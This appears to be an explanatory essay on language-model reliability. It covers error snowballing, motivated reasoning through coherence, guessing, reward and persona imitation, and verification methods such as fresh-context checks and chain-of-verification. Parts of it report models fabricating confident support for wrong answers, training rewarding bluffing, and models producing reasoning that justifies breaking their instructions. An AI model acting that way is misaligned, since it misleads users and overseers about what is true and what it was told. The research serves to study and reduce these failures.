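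Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, tested whether one-sided arguments affect a model differently when the prompt shows it already agreeing with them. Five open-weight models answered 30 contested questions after reading short arguments for one side, presented either as a paragraph or one at a time with the model shown agreeing to each. The arguments usually increased agreement with the side they supported and never reduced it, but most opinions did not change.

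When the models had to answer "I agree" or "I disagree" to a direct question, the planted assent increased agreement more than the paragraph did in three models and less in the other two. Replacing the arguments with ones about unrelated questions reduced agreement, even when the prompt presented the model as having assented to all of them. The content of the arguments must therefore matter, because a habit of saying yes can't fully explain the result.

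In *Echoes of Agreement*, a small study, Kaur (2025) had four models state their own positions on 62 political claims before they saw an argument. If stating a position committed a model to it, the models should have become harder to move. By one measure, opposing arguments moved all four models further when they had answered first. But in three of the four, the average position after the argument was almost the same whether or not the model had answered first, so the study does not settle the question. How far the models moved clearly depended on the claim. Positions on some claims, such as that consenting adults' private lives are no business of the state, hardly moved, while positions on others, such as whether punishment matters more than rehabilitation, changed readily.

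### Errors that gather in a few conversations

If errors carry forward in some conversations and not in others, an average can hide them. Suppose that a model's first answer is right 90% of the time. After a right start, each later claim is right 95% of the time, and after a wrong start, only 40% of the time. These numbers are invented. The share of later claims that are right is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.895.

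So the model's average accuracy has only fallen from 90% to 89.5%, but the errors are not spread evenly. Here are 100 such conversations, each with ten claims after the first answer.

| First answer | Conversations | Later claims | Later errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90 | 900 | 45 |
| Wrong | 10 | 100 | 60 |
| Total | 100 | 1,000 | 105 |

Ten percent of the conversations contain 57% of the later errors. If the same 105 errors fell at random, about 0.2% of conversations would have five or more, and 33% would have none. In fact, about 8% have five or more, and 54% have none.

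Because errors within a conversation are not independent, finding one gives a user reason to distrust the next claim. Before the user checks anything, the chance that the conversation started wrong is 10%. After the user finds one false later claim, that chance rises to 0.06 / 0.105, or 57%, and the chance that the next claim is right falls from 89.5% to 64%. After two false claims, the chance of a wrong start is 94%.

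The assumed contrast is larger than the one Chakrabarti measured within long answers. With a smaller contrast, errors cluster less, but the average still describes any one conversation poorly.

In the invented example, a single-shot benchmark would give 90%, the same figure as for a model whose errors never affected one another. It can't measure the 40% because it includes no claims that follow a wrong answer.

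Asking a model the same question repeatedly in fresh sessions does not show how reliably it will answer in a conversation. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that mildly distracting material in the context can make models get facts wrong, even facts they otherwise answer identically every time.

Multi-turn benchmarks can have the same blind spot if they report only the average accuracy for each turn. *Firm or Fickle?* (2025) reports one run of a GPT model in which accuracy was 74.7% in the first round and 71.9% in the eighth. A few right answers may have turned wrong while nothing else changed, or many may have turned wrong while nearly as many wrong answers turned right. Telling these cases apart requires tracking each conversation and reporting later accuracy separately for conversations that began with a right answer and those that began with a wrong one.

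### When a follow-up question adds information

A model's reply to a follow-up tells the user something about the first answer only if the model would reply differently when it was right than when it was wrong. Write a for the share of first answers that are right, and r and w for the shares of right and wrong answers that the model keeps when challenged. If the model keeps its answer, the chance that the answer is right is

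P(right | kept) = a × r / (a × r + (1 − a) × w).

If r and w are equal, the formula reduces to a, and the challenge adds no information. The table gives the results of this formula, and of the matching one for changed answers, using the rates Pal and colleagues published.

| Model and questions | First answers right | First answer right, if the model kept it | First answer right, if the model changed it |
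|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, obscure facts | 35% | 51% | 25% |
| GPT-4o, school mathematics | 90% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, obscure facts | 50% | 70% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, graduate science | 73% | 71% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, school mathematics | 98% | 100% | 91% |

Challenging GPT-4o on obscure facts was useful, because an answer it kept was twice as likely to be right as one it gave up. On school mathematics, it kept nearly all its answers, so keeping one was no sign that it was right, and only its rare changes were informative. On graduate science, Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to a challenge gave almost no information about whether its first answer was right. On school mathematics, it gave up every wrong answer but also about a fifth of the right ones, and the answers it gave up had been right 91% of the time. A user who does not know these rates cannot judge how far to trust "I'm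 sure" or "I apologize for the mistake."

Asking the model to explain itself is usually weaker than challenging it, because models explain their wrong answers too, as they did in the experiments on prime numbers. An explanation can still help when it includes a specific claim that the user can check without relying on the model. For example, a user can check "13 × 745 = 9677" with a calculator, while "It has factors" is hard to check.

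A model may not use new evidence well. Pal and colleagues gave models some of a patient's measurements, asked whether the patient had diabetes, and then supplied the rest in a second turn. For every model except GPT-4o, the probabilities from the second turn predicted the diagnoses less well than those from the first. The study did not compare this with giving all the measurements at once, so the models may have done worse because of how they read medical data, not because they had already answered.

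A follow-up question is most useful when it has a definite answer and does not invite the model to defend itself. If a model has argued that Pluto is the most massive dwarf planet, "Which is more massive, Pluto or Eris?" is a better question than "Are you sure that Pluto is the most massive?" An answer of Eris would contradict the earlier claim, but an answer of Pluto would tell the user much less, because the claim is still in the context and may have influenced the answer.

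## Whether the model has a motive

A model can fit its reasons to an answer without wanting that answer to be true. Four explanations are compatible with most of the results so far: the model continues its own text coherently, it guesses because training and tests reward guessing, training has rewarded certain conclusions, or it imitates people who argue from identity. More than one may be true, but they make different predictions.

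### Coherent continuation

A model that has said 9677 is not prime may supply a factorisation because such answers usually continue that way. This explanation is most plausible for questions like this one, because it is hard to see why anyone would have trained a model to prefer that 9677 not be prime.

If coherence is the cause, the false support should follow whichever answer is in the context. Planting the opposite answer should reverse the support, and removing the answer should eliminate it. This fits GPT-4o's ratings of Putin, which rose after an essay in his favour and fell after one against him.

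Coherence alone doesn't explain why models seldom correct themselves, though, because "No. Wait, 13 × 745 is 9685, so that was wrong" is coherent too. The explanation also has to include the rarity of corrections in the text models learned from, which Tsui found in several collections of training conversations. Coherence also doesn't explain where the wrong first answer came from.

### Guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the first answer. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

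The problem begins in pretraining, when a model learns to predict a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can know only the ones it has seen. To estimate how many it has missed, the researchers adapt a method of Alan Turing's. If many of the facts in a sample appear only once, there are probably many more that the sample does not contain at all. Let s be the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. For birthdays, the model's error rate then satisfies

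error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where 364 is the number of wrong dates for each person, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. If s is 20%, N is 100 million and δ is close to zero, the model will be wrong at least 18% of the time. The result applies to an idealized setting in which the right answers are random, and to models that have not yet had chatbot training.

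Later training could teach a model to admit that it does not know, but the usual tests discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Even a model with a 10% chance of being right gains by guessing. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right can then expect to score

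p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points (they print 2, which does not match their formula). A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it should abstain. They have since argued in *Nature* that accuracy-based tests reward unwarranted guessing, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

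If the model makes false claims because it is guessing, it should make fewer of them when wrong answers lose points. It should also be unable to reject them reliably in a fresh context, because it lacks the relevant knowledge.

Snowballed claims do not fit the second prediction. Asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 answered "No" and then wrote 13 × 745 = 9677. In a new session, it denied that 13 is a factor of 9677, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain the false factorisation. Guessing can explain the "No", but not the factorisation that followed.

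The main theorem in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* doesn't predict such claims either. It sets a minimum error rate for models that confuse true statements with false ones, and that minimum falls to zero for a model that never confuses them. In the theorem, confusion depends on the probability the model gives each statement, which is not quite the same as asking the model whether the statement is true. Kalai and colleagues mention snowballing only in a list of causes that other researchers have studied.

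Chatbot training could reward bluffing, much as a written exam might reward a student for an argument the student knows is bad. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible fabrication can receive a higher reward than an admission of ignorance. This reward, rather than missing knowledge, might explain why a model supports an answer with claims it would otherwise reject.

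### Conclusions that training rewarded

Training might also reward particular conclusions. If raters consistently prefer answers that reach one conclusion, training will strengthen whatever reasoning leads there, whether or not it is sound. A model trained this way should favor that conclusion in every fresh context, even with no earlier answer to defend. If a user gets it to write the opposite, it should tend to return to the conclusion it was trained to favor.

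*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) found that when a model's training conflicts with its written instructions, the model increasingly produces reasoning that justifies breaking those instructions.

Ben Hoffman's informal case study *Ideologies Embed Taboos Against Common Knowledge Formation* describes models that concede a point and later argue as if they had not. In one conversation, ChatGPT was reluctant to recommend taking poultry off the heat below 165°F, the official US guideline. Hoffman gave it US Department of Agriculture data showing that lower temperatures kill the same bacteria if the meat is held there longer. When he walked it through the calculation, it accepted 145°F as safe with a threefold margin. In later replies it drifted back toward 160–165°F unless he kept the analysis in view.

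The other conversations were about Iranian missile strikes on US bases in the Gulf. Asked whether Iran had aimed only at military targets, Grok answered both yes and no in the same reply, and kept doing so for about ten turns. ChatGPT immediately gave the answer that Grok and Claude reached only after he pressed them.

The main analysis, which Claude wrote at Hoffman's request, suggests that a model can derive a conclusion that conflicts with an institution's account but cannot keep that conclusion as a premise in later reasoning. It adds that motivated reasoning in people may often be a failure of this kind rather than a deliberate defence of a belief.

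The poultry conversation is the most relevant here because the model returned to the official figure of 165°F after writing 145°F. If it were simply staying consistent with its earlier answer, it should have gone on defending 145°F. The return suggests that something in its training favored 165°F. That need not have been a reward, since 165°F is probably by far the most common figure for cooking poultry in its training data.

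One commenter on the case study thought instead that developers had trained the models to hedge about wars and to defer to standard advice on food, because it is easy to make a dangerous cooking method sound reasonable. Hoffman replied that such training should produce more open hedging, not contradictions and forgotten conclusions. He thought it more likely that training had punished certain conclusions, or that the models had learned from the writing of people who treat those conclusions as taboo.

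Another commenter read the conversation with Claude and could not see the fault. The paragraph Hoffman objected to was about Iran's crackdown on protesters, not its missile targets, and Claude seemed to have muddled its own earlier point. Claude had also agreed that something was wrong before it could say what, which looks more like sycophancy than insight into its own reasoning. A third commenter said the "incognito" sessions in which other copies of Claude criticized the analysis might still have contained the user's custom instructions.

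All this evidence is anecdotal because it comes from only a few conversations, with no repeated runs and no neutral topics for comparison, and one of the models under study wrote the analysis. A proper test would measure how often a model abandons a concession that goes against official advice, and compare this with how often it abandons equally unfamiliar concessions on subjects that have no official advice.

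### Imitating people who argue from identity

Models learn from text written by many people who accept or reject evidence according to their politics. If a prompt tells a model to answer as such a person, an accurate imitation will include that person's mistakes. The bias should then change direction when the persona changes, even if the model has no earlier answer to defend and was not rewarded for reaching a particular conclusion.

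*Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* (Dash, Reymond and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight models, using eight personas that covered four political and socio-demographic attributes. The models judged the truth of news headlines and interpreted numerical evidence from scientific studies, two tasks taken from experiments on people.

Identity can affect how people do the numerical task. Suppose that crime fell in 150 of 200 cities that restricted guns and in 45 of 50 cities that did not. The larger count makes the restrictions look effective, but crime fell in only 75% of the cities with restrictions, compared with 90% of those without. A supporter of gun control might stop at the counts, while an opponent would have a reason to work out the rates.

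The models were up to 9% worse at telling true headlines from false ones when given a persona. With political personas, they were up to 90% more likely to interpret evidence on gun control correctly when the right answer suited the persona's side. If this is a relative increase in probability, a model that was right 40% of the time when the answer went against its persona's side would be right 76% of the time when the answer suited it. The 9% and 90% figures are maximums, so the typical effects may be much smaller.

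The result on headlines is weak evidence of motivated reasoning, because a persona can lower accuracy for other reasons. In *Bias Runs Deep* (2023), a model scored 33% lower on average on reasoning tests when given the persona of a physically disabled person than when given that of an able-bodied person. The questions had little to do with disability, so the model had no preferred conclusion to protect. The gun-control result is better evidence, because accuracy with the same kind of persona rose or fell depending on which side the numbers supported.

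Dash and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by changing the prompt, but this mostly failed. Either a strong motive or imitation could explain the failure. Telling a model to play a partisan conflicts with telling it to reason without bias, and a convincing partisan may reason badly even when trying to be fair.

A larger experiment found that a persona's political leaning also affects how it treats a speaker. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) had one model, gpt-oss-20b, play 791 personas defined by their values and biographies. The personas judged 1,075 social media posts by three Spanish party leaders: Pedro Sánchez on the centre left, Alberto Núñez Feijóo on the centre right and Santiago Abascal on the radical right. Each persona saw the same text four times, once with no author and once under each leader's name. The researchers asked about the personas'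 politics separately and left the answers out of the prompts for judging posts.

The table shows how much each name changed support for a post, on a scale from −1 (reject) to +1 (support).

| Characters | Sánchez | Feijóo | Abascal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −0.047 | −0.116 | −0.288 |
| Centre | −0.123 | −0.121 | −0.195 |
| Right | −0.129 | −0.049 | −0.072 |

The characters did not always spare their own side. On posts about corruption, those on the left penalized Sánchez's name as heavily as Feijóo's.

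The comparison with real voters is also consistent with imitation. Left, centre and right characters ranked the leaders in the same order as the matching groups of respondents in all 23 monthly polls up to June 2024, the model's stated knowledge cutoff. Respondents on the right have since moved toward Abascal, and their order matched the characters' in only 4 of the 20 polls from January 2025 on. The model seems to have reproduced voter preferences it had learned from older text, although the timing alone cannot prove this.

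*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) describes a mechanism that could support this kind of imitation. Using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress, Tam found a direction in a model's activations that separated Republican from Democratic text with an AUC of 0.945. Amplifying or removing the component along that direction as the model wrote changed its output. A model could therefore use the same direction to write as a supporter of either party without sharing either party's aims.

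### Models without a persona

Pate and colleagues repeated four studies of human motivated reasoning on models without personas, and the models did not show the human pattern. The topics included an energy law, fracking, oil drilling and tax cuts. In the original energy study, for example, people agreed more with their party after learning they would have to justify their party affiliation.

The researchers checked whether each cue at least moved the models' opinions in the same direction as people's. They scored every condition as a rise, a fall or no significant change. On the energy law, the models matched the human result in 36% to 71% of conditions, depending on the model. In the study of oil drilling and immigration, they matched it in only 17% to 54%. Asking the models to give reasons before answering did not produce the human pattern either.

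The models' opinions were also less closely related to the arguments they had read than people's opinions were. In the two human studies that measured this, average support for a policy closely followed how much stronger people found the arguments for it than the arguments against it, with rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.90. For the models, the correlations ranged from 0.19 to 0.77. A model whose opinions are only weakly related to its own judgment of the arguments is reasoning poorly, but it isn't necessarily reasoning toward a conclusion it prefers.

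These results are compatible with those of Dash and colleagues, because the two studies used different setups and measured different outcomes. Dash and colleagues gave the models an identity and checked whether they were right more often when the truth suited that identity. In their main experiments, Pate and colleagues gave the models no identity and checked whether their opinions moved as people's had. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar contrast within one study. Models playing a neutral social media user generally did not endorse messages that used persuasion techniques, while partisan personas made the models' endorsements more polarized.

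However, giving a model an identity does not always produce the human pattern. Pate and colleagues repeated the study of fracking and carbon nanotubes with personas that specified party, ideology, age, income and other traits. The models' answers changed, but their correlations with the human results stayed below 0.24 and were not statistically significant. This limits how far the findings on personas generalize but does not contradict them. The cue in that study was doubt about the science, not a party's endorsement. The models had also supported both technologies in almost every condition of the main experiment, which left little variation to compare with people's.

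Neither study shows that a model wants a conclusion to be true. In the persona experiments, the prompt specified whose reasoning to imitate, so a successful imitation would produce biased answers. The replication doesn't show that models have no desires, because its cues appeal to human party loyalty, and a model that wanted something else would have no reason to respond to them.

### Which uses of "motivated" the evidence supports

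Experiments support "motivated" as a description of behaviour. In several of them, something other than the evidence determined a model's answer, and the reasons it gave changed to support that answer. The word is accurate whether the cause was coherence, reward or imitation. It does not fit a guess about a fact the model doesn't know, because the model has no better information to misrepresent.

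"Motivated" could also mean that training has given a model a lasting tendency toward a conclusion, and that the model bends its reasoning to reach it. Researchers have found evidence of this in models deliberately trained to favour an outcome. The evidence is much weaker for ordinary chatbots, and Hoffman's conversations add little to it.

The evidence does not support the claim that a model desires its conclusion. A desire should persist when the persona and the wording change. It should also lead the model to try another way of reaching its conclusion when the first is blocked. For example, a model that desired a verdict should offer new arguments for it when it could no longer use the old ones, even with no earlier verdict in the context. None of these experiments tested for both persistence and the use of alternative means.

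### An experiment to separate coherence from reward

Existing chatbots are poor subjects for this test because outsiders rarely know which conclusions their training rewarded. Researchers could instead create the reward themselves. They could invent many disputes about whether something is safe, such as a fictional bridge, and write a short file of facts for each, with evidence on both sides. They would then train two copies of one open-weight model on these disputes, rewarding one copy for the verdict "safe" and the other for "unsafe", whatever reasons it gave.

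Next, the researchers would begin each copy's reply with a verdict they chose and let the copy write the supporting reasons. Otherwise, each copy would open with the verdict it had learned to give, and nobody could tell whether its false claims came from the reward or from the opening verdict. The researchers would count a claim only if it contradicts the file and the same copy rejects it when given the file in a fresh context with no verdict.

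Let y be the number of false claims in favour of "safe" minus the number in favour of "unsafe", per 100 replies. Let v be +1 if the planted verdict is "safe" and −1 if it is "unsafe", and let z be the same for the rewarded verdict. In the simplest case,

y = c × v + r × z,

where c is the effect of coherence and r the effect of the reward. The table gives invented results for three possibilities. In the last column, c is 20 and r is 10.

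| Rewarded verdict | Planted verdict | Coherence only | Reward only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | +30 | +30 | +30 |
| Safe | Unsafe | −30 | +30 | −10 |
| Unsafe | Safe | +30 | −30 | +10 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −30 | −30 | −30 |

Only the two middle rows distinguish between the explanations. When the planted verdict is also the rewarded one, both explanations predict the same false claims. This is probably true of most ordinary conversations, since a model usually opens with the answer its training favours.

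The experiment would also need a third copy of the model, trained for just as long but with rewards that did not depend on the verdict. Any further training might change how closely a model follows its own text, as chatbot training seems to have done in Armstrong's experiments. The reward might also change what a copy accepts as true. If the copy trained to say "safe" also misread the file in a fresh context, it would have learned a mistake, and its false claims would not count as motivated reasoning.

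## Checking a claim away from the text that produced it

A user can check whether a model's reasons are true, whatever made the model fit them to its answer. The check is most useful when the model cannot see the answer that the reasons support, because a model that sees its own answer tends to stand by it. Other remedies change how the model writes, such as having it reason before answering, adding "Wait" after an error, removing an internal direction, or training it against premature confidence. A check in a fresh context needs only another session, and it works on an answer that already exists.

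### A procedure for a contested question

Suppose that a user wants to know whether a country should build more nuclear power stations.

1. Collect neutral facts. In a first session, ask for the main facts about costs, building times, safety and emissions, without mentioning a position or asking for a verdict. Save the list.
2. Ask for each side's case in a separate session. Neither session should contain the list or the other side's case. Tell the model to use only true claims, and that it may say the case is weak.
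3. Extract the factual claims. Split each case into single statements that someone could check, and set aside value judgements, such as that the climate matters more than cost.
4. Put each claim as a neutral question in a fresh context. If one case claims that no country has ever built a reactor in under five years, ask "What is the shortest time in which any country has built a power reactor?" Ask two or three times, in different words.
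5. Compare the answers with the claim and with the fact list. If they all agree, accept the claim for now. If any of them conflict, mark it as disputed.
6. Look up the disputed claims in outside sources, along with any claim on which the decision depends.

Because the sessions are separate, their order matters only to the user, who might let one side's case influence which facts to ask about if they read that case first. The list of facts also helps show what each case leaves out, as in the Pluto example. A new chat may not be a fresh context if the product carries over memories or custom instructions, so the user should switch these off.

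The studies described below support parts of this procedure, but none of them tested all of it on contested questions.

### How much error remains

Suppose that the two cases contain 100 factual claims, of which 20 are false. A check in a fresh context catches 80% of the false claims, and a check in the same context catches 30%. The share of claims that are false and escape the check is then

- fresh context: 0.20 × (1 − 0.80) = 4%
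- same context: 0.20 × (1 − 0.30) = 14%.

These rates are assumptions, but they are in line with published results. The 80% lies between the rates at which ChatGPT and GPT-4 rejected their own easily checked false claims in the snowballing experiments. The 30% is close to the best retraction rate that Yang and Jia found in their small models.

A check can also reject true claims. The table assumes that both checks wrongly reject 10% of them.

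| | Fresh context | Same context |
|---|---|---|
| False claims caught | 16 | 6 |
| False claims missed | 4 | 14 |
| True claims rejected | 8 | 8 |
| Claims to look up | 24 | 14 |
| False claims among those accepted | 4 of 76 (5.3%) | 14 of 86 (16.3%) |

The fresh check leaves the user with 24 claims to look up instead of 100. A checker that rejects too many true claims would leave the user with more. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model reviewing its own answers rejected 35% of the correct ones. At that rate, the user would have to look up 44 claims, of which 28 are true and 16 false. Deleting every rejected claim would therefore remove more true claims than false ones.

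### Errors the model believes everywhere

If the four claims were missed by chance, a second fresh check that also caught 80% would miss fewer than one of them on average. But if the model learned four wrong facts in training, further checks will miss all four. A new session removes the earlier text from the context but doesn't change what the network has learned. The neutral fact list will probably contain the same mistakes, because it comes from the same model.

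Another model helps check a claim to the extent that it makes different mistakes. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, self-review produced 6.6 rejections for each useful repair and no significant gain in accuracy. A reviewer from a different model family produced 2.3 rejections per useful repair and a significant gain. But two models that learned from the same web pages may share an error, and some errors are hard for any model to find. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of checking difficult mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were both worst at catching errors in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's poor result on its own work may not reflect bias toward it.

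Only the last step of the procedure can catch an error that every model in use shares. If the user has a model compare claims with a source, a verdict of "not supported" is weak evidence that a claim is false, so it is safer for the user to read the source. *Peerify* (2026) tests automated checks of claims made in peer reviews of scientific papers. The researchers inspected 150 of the checkers' errors. In 83, the checker had the right passage but did not accept the claim because the passage did not repeat some fine detail. In another 54, the search did not retrieve the passage.

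### Chain-of-verification

The best-known test of this kind of separation is *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023). Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues had a model write a draft, write questions to check its facts, answer them, and then revise the draft.

The main experiments used Llama 65B and varied what was in the context when the model answered its questions. The joint version kept the draft in the context. The two-step version included all the questions but not the draft. In the factored version, the model answered each question in a separate prompt. The table shows the share of correct answers in two kinds of list, and the share of facts in biographies that an automatic checker found to be supported.

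| Method | People by profession and birthplace | Wikipedia categories | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17% | 12% | 55.9% |
| Joint | 29% | 15% | 60.8% |
| Two-step | 36% | 21% | not tested |
| Factored | 32% | 22% | 63.7% |
| Factored, with a separate comparison | not tested | not tested | 71.4% |

Removing the draft from the context helped on every task, but on the birthplace lists, most of the improvement came from adding any check, even one made with the draft in context. The largest single gain in the biographies came from an added step that compared each answer with the draft, which required having both in context. The procedure above therefore produces the answers without the draft and compares them with it in a separate step.

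Checking also removed right answers. With the two-step method, the average number of wrong names in a birthplace list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the average number of right names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. Dhuliawala and colleagues call the loss of right names relatively small, though it is more than a third. The biographies lost a smaller share of their supported facts. Multiplying the number of facts by the share supported gives about 9.3 supported facts before checking and 8.8 after, while unsupported facts fell from about 7.3 to 3.5. The method also uses more computation, because the model must write and answer extra questions.

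Dhuliawala and colleagues report that only about 17% of the names in the original birthplace lists were right, but the model answered about 70% of questions about individual names correctly. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of checking names separately, because recalling where one person was born is easier than naming people born in a given city.

The wording of the questions mattered a little. On the Wikipedia lists, 22% of answers were right with open questions in separate prompts, and 19% with yes/no questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues also observed that ChatGPT tended to agree with a claim put to it as a yes/no question, whether or not it was true. A three-point difference on 55 test questions is weak evidence, but open questions are no harder to ask.

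The model was an early one without chatbot training, and the questions had settled answers. The method also relies on what the model already knows. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that the method may therefore confirm a wrong answer in specialized fields such as engineering.

A more recent experiment found a smaller benefit. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts. The score was F1, which combines the share of errors a reviewer finds with the share of its reports that are correct. Review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, and a second review in the session that had produced the work scored 21.7%. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and its difference from the fresh session could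 easily be chance. An earlier version of the study reported a clear advantage over the single review, but that advantage turned out to come from the first run.

Song's fresh reviewer still read the whole document, including its false statements. A neutral question about a reactor's construction time also keeps the claim out of the context, which may be why chain-of-verification gained more. Checks inside a model's own reasoning, where all the earlier text stays visible, seem to change very little. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) found that the overwhelming majority of these checks confirmed the earlier step, although many of those steps were right.

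### Retrying without the failed attempt

Programmers can readily test whether a model does better without its earlier work. In self-repair, a coding system returns a failed program to the model with the test results and asks for a correction. Researchers usually compare self-repair with not retrying at all, so they credit the feedback with gains that a second attempt would have produced anyway. In a July preprint, *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) compared self-repair with blind resampling, asking the original question again with no sign of the failed program.

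The models had up to eight retries on each of 378 short Python tasks. The table gives the share of tasks they solved and, in brackets, the number of tokens they wrote.

| Qwen2.5-Coder size | Blind resampling | Failed program and a notice that it was wrong | Failed program and test results | The same, with a written diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 74.9% (63,000) | 68.8% (90,000) | 68.8% (129,000) | 68.8% (345,000) |
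| 3B | 77.8% (76,000) | 70.9% (89,000) | 73.5% (84,000) | 74.3% (284,000) |
| 7B | 82.0% (49,000) | 80.2% (59,000) | 81.0% (55,000) | 82.8% (122,000) |

The two smaller models did worse with the failed program in the context than without it. Adding the test results to the notice did not measurably improve performance. When the prompt included the failed program, 33% to 68% of the retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% of consecutive attempts under blind resampling. Verma also tried adding solutions to other tasks to the prompt and found no measurable effect, so the extra length probably did not cause the decline.

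At 7 billion parameters, the methods were statistically tied. Verma repeated the test on two DeepSeek models and found that the penalty for working from a first attempt was largest for models whose first attempts were poor, ranging from 13.8 points for the weakest to 1.9 for the strongest. A large current model may therefore lose little by working from its first attempt.

The result also depends on having a test that can identify a right answer. A task counted as solved if any attempt passed, so varied attempts helped. If a user asks eight times what a nuclear power station costs and gets four different figures, the user can't tell from the answers which is right, only that the figure needs looking up.

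### Leaving out the model's earlier answers

A user who doesn't want to restart a long conversation for every question can keep their own messages and remove only the model's replies. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, running GPT-5.2 and three open models of 4 to 20 billion parameters on 350 real conversations. They used GPT-5 to compare the new answers.

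Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary gave answers of similar quality in three of the four models, using about an eighth of the context. Removing the replies altogether gave similar quality in only one model. Of the later messages, 36.4% were classified as new requests that made sense alone, and the answers to these lost little quality. Other messages couldn't be answered without the earlier reply. For example, one user asked for references and then wrote "The second one is not working", which a model can't interpret without the list.

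Huang and colleagues also had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 729 of GPT-5.2's answers for harmful carry-over, and it flagged 14.3% of them. In 27 cases, a false fact from an earlier reply reappeared. When they replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the carry-over disappeared in every case they tested. That rules out length as the cause, but the result is unsurprising, because a model is unlikely to carry over a fact that is no longer there. The earlier replies also came from the original chat logs, so in these cases GPT-5.2 was repeating another model's mistakes as its own.

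Removing a model's earlier replies can do harm as well as good. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, a September 2026 preprint, Li, Li and colleagues gave five models the split instructions of Laban and Hayashi. Two newer models among them, GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, still scored 13.7 and 16.4 points lower with split instructions than with complete ones. The researchers then replaced every reply before the last with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again.

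On the tasks with a right or wrong answer, replacing the model's earlier replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures, so the success rate rose from 69.1% to 74.7%. Across all the tasks, the average score rose by only 2.7 points. It rose by 22.3 points on writing commands to other software and fell by 13.3 on programming, perhaps because the earlier replies contained useful parts of the program. DeepSeek V3.2's overall score fell by 14.9 points. Padding the replacements to the length of the original replies made almost no difference.

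Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. On average, 31.5% of the replacements in a conversation helped, 10.8% hurt and the rest changed nothing. Some of the improvements may be luck. The researchers tried replacing about six replies per conversation, and when they repeated 60 of the strongest replacements, 17 did not have the same kind of effect every time. A reply's position was a poor guide to whether it mattered, so a user can't rely on deleting the oldest or newest one.

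### Locating the faulty turn

*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, preprint, October 2026) offers a way to find the turn that misled the model. The main test is a game of twenty questions in which the model guesses. The model rules out some candidates after each reply from the user, and may rule out the right one if it misunderstands a reply. A wrong guess does not identify the turn where the error occurred.

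Their method, Loci, gives each remaining candidate x a probability b(x), which is higher if x fits more of the earlier turns. The probability that turn i was faulty is the total probability of the candidates it ruled out:

cᵢ = sum of b(x) over every candidate x that turn i ruled out.

Suppose a user wants a flight "not before 6 p.m." and the model, at turn 2, keeps only flights before 6 p.m. After the user rejects its suggestion, three candidates remain. Flight A conflicts only with turn 2, flight B with turns 2 and 3, and flight C with turns 1 and 3. If we assume each turn is 90% reliable, we can weight each candidate by multiplying 0.9 for every turn it fits and 0.1 for every turn it conflicts with. The weights are 0.081 for A and 0.009 each for B and C, which correspond to probabilities of about 82%, 9% and 9%. Turn 2 ruled out A and B, so it has a 91% chance of being faulty, compared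 with 18% for turn 3 and 9% for turn 1.

If the highest probability is above an upper threshold, Loci deletes what the model inferred at that turn. If it is between the upper and lower thresholds, Loci asks the user to confirm the inference. If it is below the lower threshold, the conversation continues unchanged. The table shows the average number of further questions, confirmations and wrong guesses before the model got the right answer.

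| Task | Starting again | Best simpler way of choosing turns to confirm | Loci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty questions, planted errors | 63.8 | 13.5 | 10.0 |
| Twenty questions, the model's own errors | 41.8 | 20.2 | 8.1 |
| Travel and booking requests, planted errors | 3.2 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

Loci reduced the effort needed to recover from the model's own errors by 46% to 79%, depending on the subject. In the hardest version with planted errors, Loci's first choice was a faulty turn 74.4% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best simpler method. When Llama 3.1 8B had to pick out its own faulty turns, recovery took much longer, and Loci reduced the effort by 41.1%. Morosini and colleagues suggest that the original misunderstanding also distorts the model's diagnosis. They did not test a fresh copy of the model on the same task, so Llama may simply be bad at finding faulty turns.

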